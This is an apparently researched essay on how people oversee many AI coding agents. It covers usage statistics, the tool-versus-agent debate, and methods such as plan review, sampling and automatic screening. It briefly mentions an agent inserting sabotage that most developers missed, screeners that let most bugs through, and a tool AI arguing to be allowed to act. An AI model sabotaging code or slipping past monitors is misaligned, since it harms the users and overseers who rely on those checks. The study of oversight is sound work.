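Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. The study used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each transcript and classify them by who made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

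So people mostly decided what the software was for, while the agent decided how it worked. But the percentages give every decision the same weight, and one choice of approach can matter more than 50 choices of file. The count may also leave out assumptions the agent never mentioned.

Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, with about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions and 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. People who knew the subject well also got more work from each prompt. Sessions the model rated as expert had 12 actions and 3,200 words of output per prompt, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices.

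Novice sessions ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate and more expert users. Knowledge of the subject may therefore raise a person's fan-out, because an agent can work usefully for longer on a precise instruction. But the model's expertise ratings were based partly on how precise the instructions were and who corrected whom, so some people may have been rated as experts because their sessions went well. The study also excludes sessions that ran without a person taking part.

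Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which takes about ten minutes to read at 238 words a minute, the adult reading speed that Long and colleagues cite. Someone who read everything could keep two agents busy only if each turn lasted at least ten minutes. The Decoder reported that the median turn in early 2026 lasted about 45 seconds, although the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 a few months earlier. People who run several agents on ordinary tasks can't be reading everything the agents write.

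*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research departments. These ratios measure time, not output. As 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) points out, three agents working for an hour count as three hours.

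Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded with what the report calls "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools to see what the agents are doing. According to the Korean summary, the share of meta-work rose from 10% to 22%.

Agents also spend about 80% of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person to reply, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). Meanwhile, people may be busy with other agents or in meetings, where the median employee spends 20% more time than a year ago, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Either way, a manager who wants more from the agents will be tempted to make them wait for people less often.

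### Whether agents will displace tools

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work as a tool. A tool calculates the best action and shows it to the user, whereas an agent takes that action itself. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to change the settings or ignore the route. He thought such an AI could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent, because it would have no goal that it might trick people to achieve.

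Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would displace tools for two reasons. The economic reason is that waiting for a person limits a system's speed. If a person takes up half of a trading system's decision time, improving the software can never make the system more than twice as fast, and a competitor without the person will beat it. As the AI improves, the person holds it back more, so an AI that can work alone may eventually be worth using even if it is worse in other ways.

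Gwern's other reason is that agents should reach better answers. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to keep thinking, much as a medical trial that adapts to its early results can often stop sooner than one with a fixed plan. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by reporting its answer and taking no other action, so with enough experience of when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the shift to agents, but expects the pressure for it to continue.

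The economic prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a 2025 restatement of the case, says that AI companies are building agents because it makes business sense and users want them. The evidence on choosing next steps is more mixed. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour. Its best model in April 2026, shown only the earlier work, suggested a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model the previous November. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, models did better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged the suggestions, and newer models may do better.

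Critics of Gwern's argument reply that tools and agents can specialise. A large model trained only to predict could do most of the difficult thinking, and a simple agent could use its answers. Systems can also fall between those that only advise and those that can do anything. Trading programs, for example, act very quickly without a person but within strict limits. And much software, such as spreadsheets, has stayed passive because people don't want it to act on its own.

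Keeping an AI as a tool may not keep people in control. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the most effective resources available, including the AI itself. A tool that looks for the best plan might therefore recommend that its owner let it act. Gwern adds that a person who checks every recommendation can still miss a dangerous one, especially if its summary leaves out the drawback.

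Mixed-initiative design falls between Karnofsky's tool and Gwern's agent, and Gwern's second argument partly supports it. A system that lets the biologist steer or hand everything over can do anything a purely autonomous agent can. The option to steer makes the result worse only if she steers when she shouldn't or if steering takes time that her competitors save. The research on synergy suggests that people often steer when they shouldn't.

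How much that time matters depends on the work. In trading, a thousandth of a second can decide who makes the profit. A grant proposal finished in an hour has no advantage over one finished in a week if both are due in March. But a rival laboratory could use the saved time to submit ten proposals, so a funder that limits the number of applications would also protect people who write their own.

### Ways to ration attention

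If the biologist runs several agents, she has to choose what to look at. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that reducing supervision moves the work of checking but doesn't remove it. Someone still has to decide before a run what the agent may do, and afterwards check the result and repair any damage. The table compares four ways she can use her attention.

| What she looks at | What she still decides | Authorship she gives up |
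|---|---|---|
| Plans | The aims, the approach and what counts as finished | Choices the agent makes while carrying out the plan |
| Steps with high stakes or no way back | Whether those steps go ahead | Most of the content, because text is easy to change |
| Random samples | Whether the general quality is good enough | Everything outside the sample, and the first draft of everything in it |
| Problems that an automatic screener flags | How to resolve them | Everything the screener passes, and the choice of what deserves attention |

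Controlling the plan preserves the most authorship for the time it takes. If she spends 10 minutes on a plan and 5 on the result of a two-hour run, her fan-out is 9. People already tend to work this way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing agents while configuring them and planning the work, and keep checking afterwards. The danger is that they check only the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

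*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends concentrating attention before important changes that are hard to undo, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the user. This makes sense for payments and deletions, but it would leave most of the proposal to the agent, as would reserving permission prompts for irreversible actions.

Decisions also become harder to reverse over time. On the first morning, she can take a minute to replace the method for measuring heat damage. By the evening, three agents may have built a budget, a timetable and a staffing plan around it. A designer could therefore treat a choice as high-stakes if many later steps depend on it, even if the choice is only a line of text.

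**Sampling.** Random checks suit large numbers of similar outputs, such as summaries of papers. If the biologist checks 59 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the summaries contain an error. A sample of 59 is enough whether her agents wrote 1,000 summaries or 100,000, so sampling is the only one of the four methods whose workload needn't grow with the number of agents.

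However, sampling measures quality without doing much to improve it. If 50 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, a sample of 59 will contain about three of them, and the other 47 will remain unless she has the whole batch redone. Sampling is also bad at finding rare but serious errors. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs, she would have to check about 3,000. And sampling is little use for a single proposal, because a paragraph she skips may contain the claim that matters.

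A second AI can screen everything the agents produce and pass on only what looks wrong. If each agent can work unattended for 20 minutes, and screening cuts the average attention it then needs from 5 minutes to 1.5, one person can direct about 14 agents instead of 5. According to 爱范儿, one Anthropic engineer already has an AI assistant that screens requests from the other agents.

She then misses whatever the screener misses. In a test on past changes to Anthropic's code, an automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a gain, since human engineers had missed those bugs, but the other two-thirds would still have got through. People can also ignore what a screener tells them. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that an agent had inserted sabotage. Even with explicit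 warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Screening cases for human review reduces reviewers' work more when a system's uncertainty estimates better predict its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, reviewers had to check 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. The same reviewers could therefore handle about a third more cases with the second system.

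For authorship, a screener's main weakness is that it needs a standard of what is wrong. It can find a budget that doesn't add up, but a proposal may contain no errors and still argue something the biologist doesn't believe. Claude Code's safety classifier was similarly weakest at judging what the user had agreed to.

There is little direct evidence on which method works best with agents that run for hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the oversight research it uses predates such agents. It recommends using automatic monitoring to direct people to the cases that need judgement, and leaving the decision to a named person, who must have enough time, evidence and authority to stop the work.

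The biologist can combine these methods according to how much she cares about each part of the proposal. She might write the aims herself, approve the plan for the methods section, check a sample of the literature summaries, have a screener test the arithmetic, and then read the whole proposal herself before submitting it. She would then be the author of the argument but not of the literature review, and she may prefer that.

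Such an arrangement works only while she has time for all of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which agents produce more than people can review "oversight saturation", and warns that it can set in long before anything visibly fails. She can guard against it by deciding how long a proper check takes before she chooses how many agents to start. If the check takes 20 minutes and an agent runs for an hour, she can direct four at most, and fewer once she allows for waiting and switching. If she starts ten, she will have to shorten the checks or let finished work pile up.
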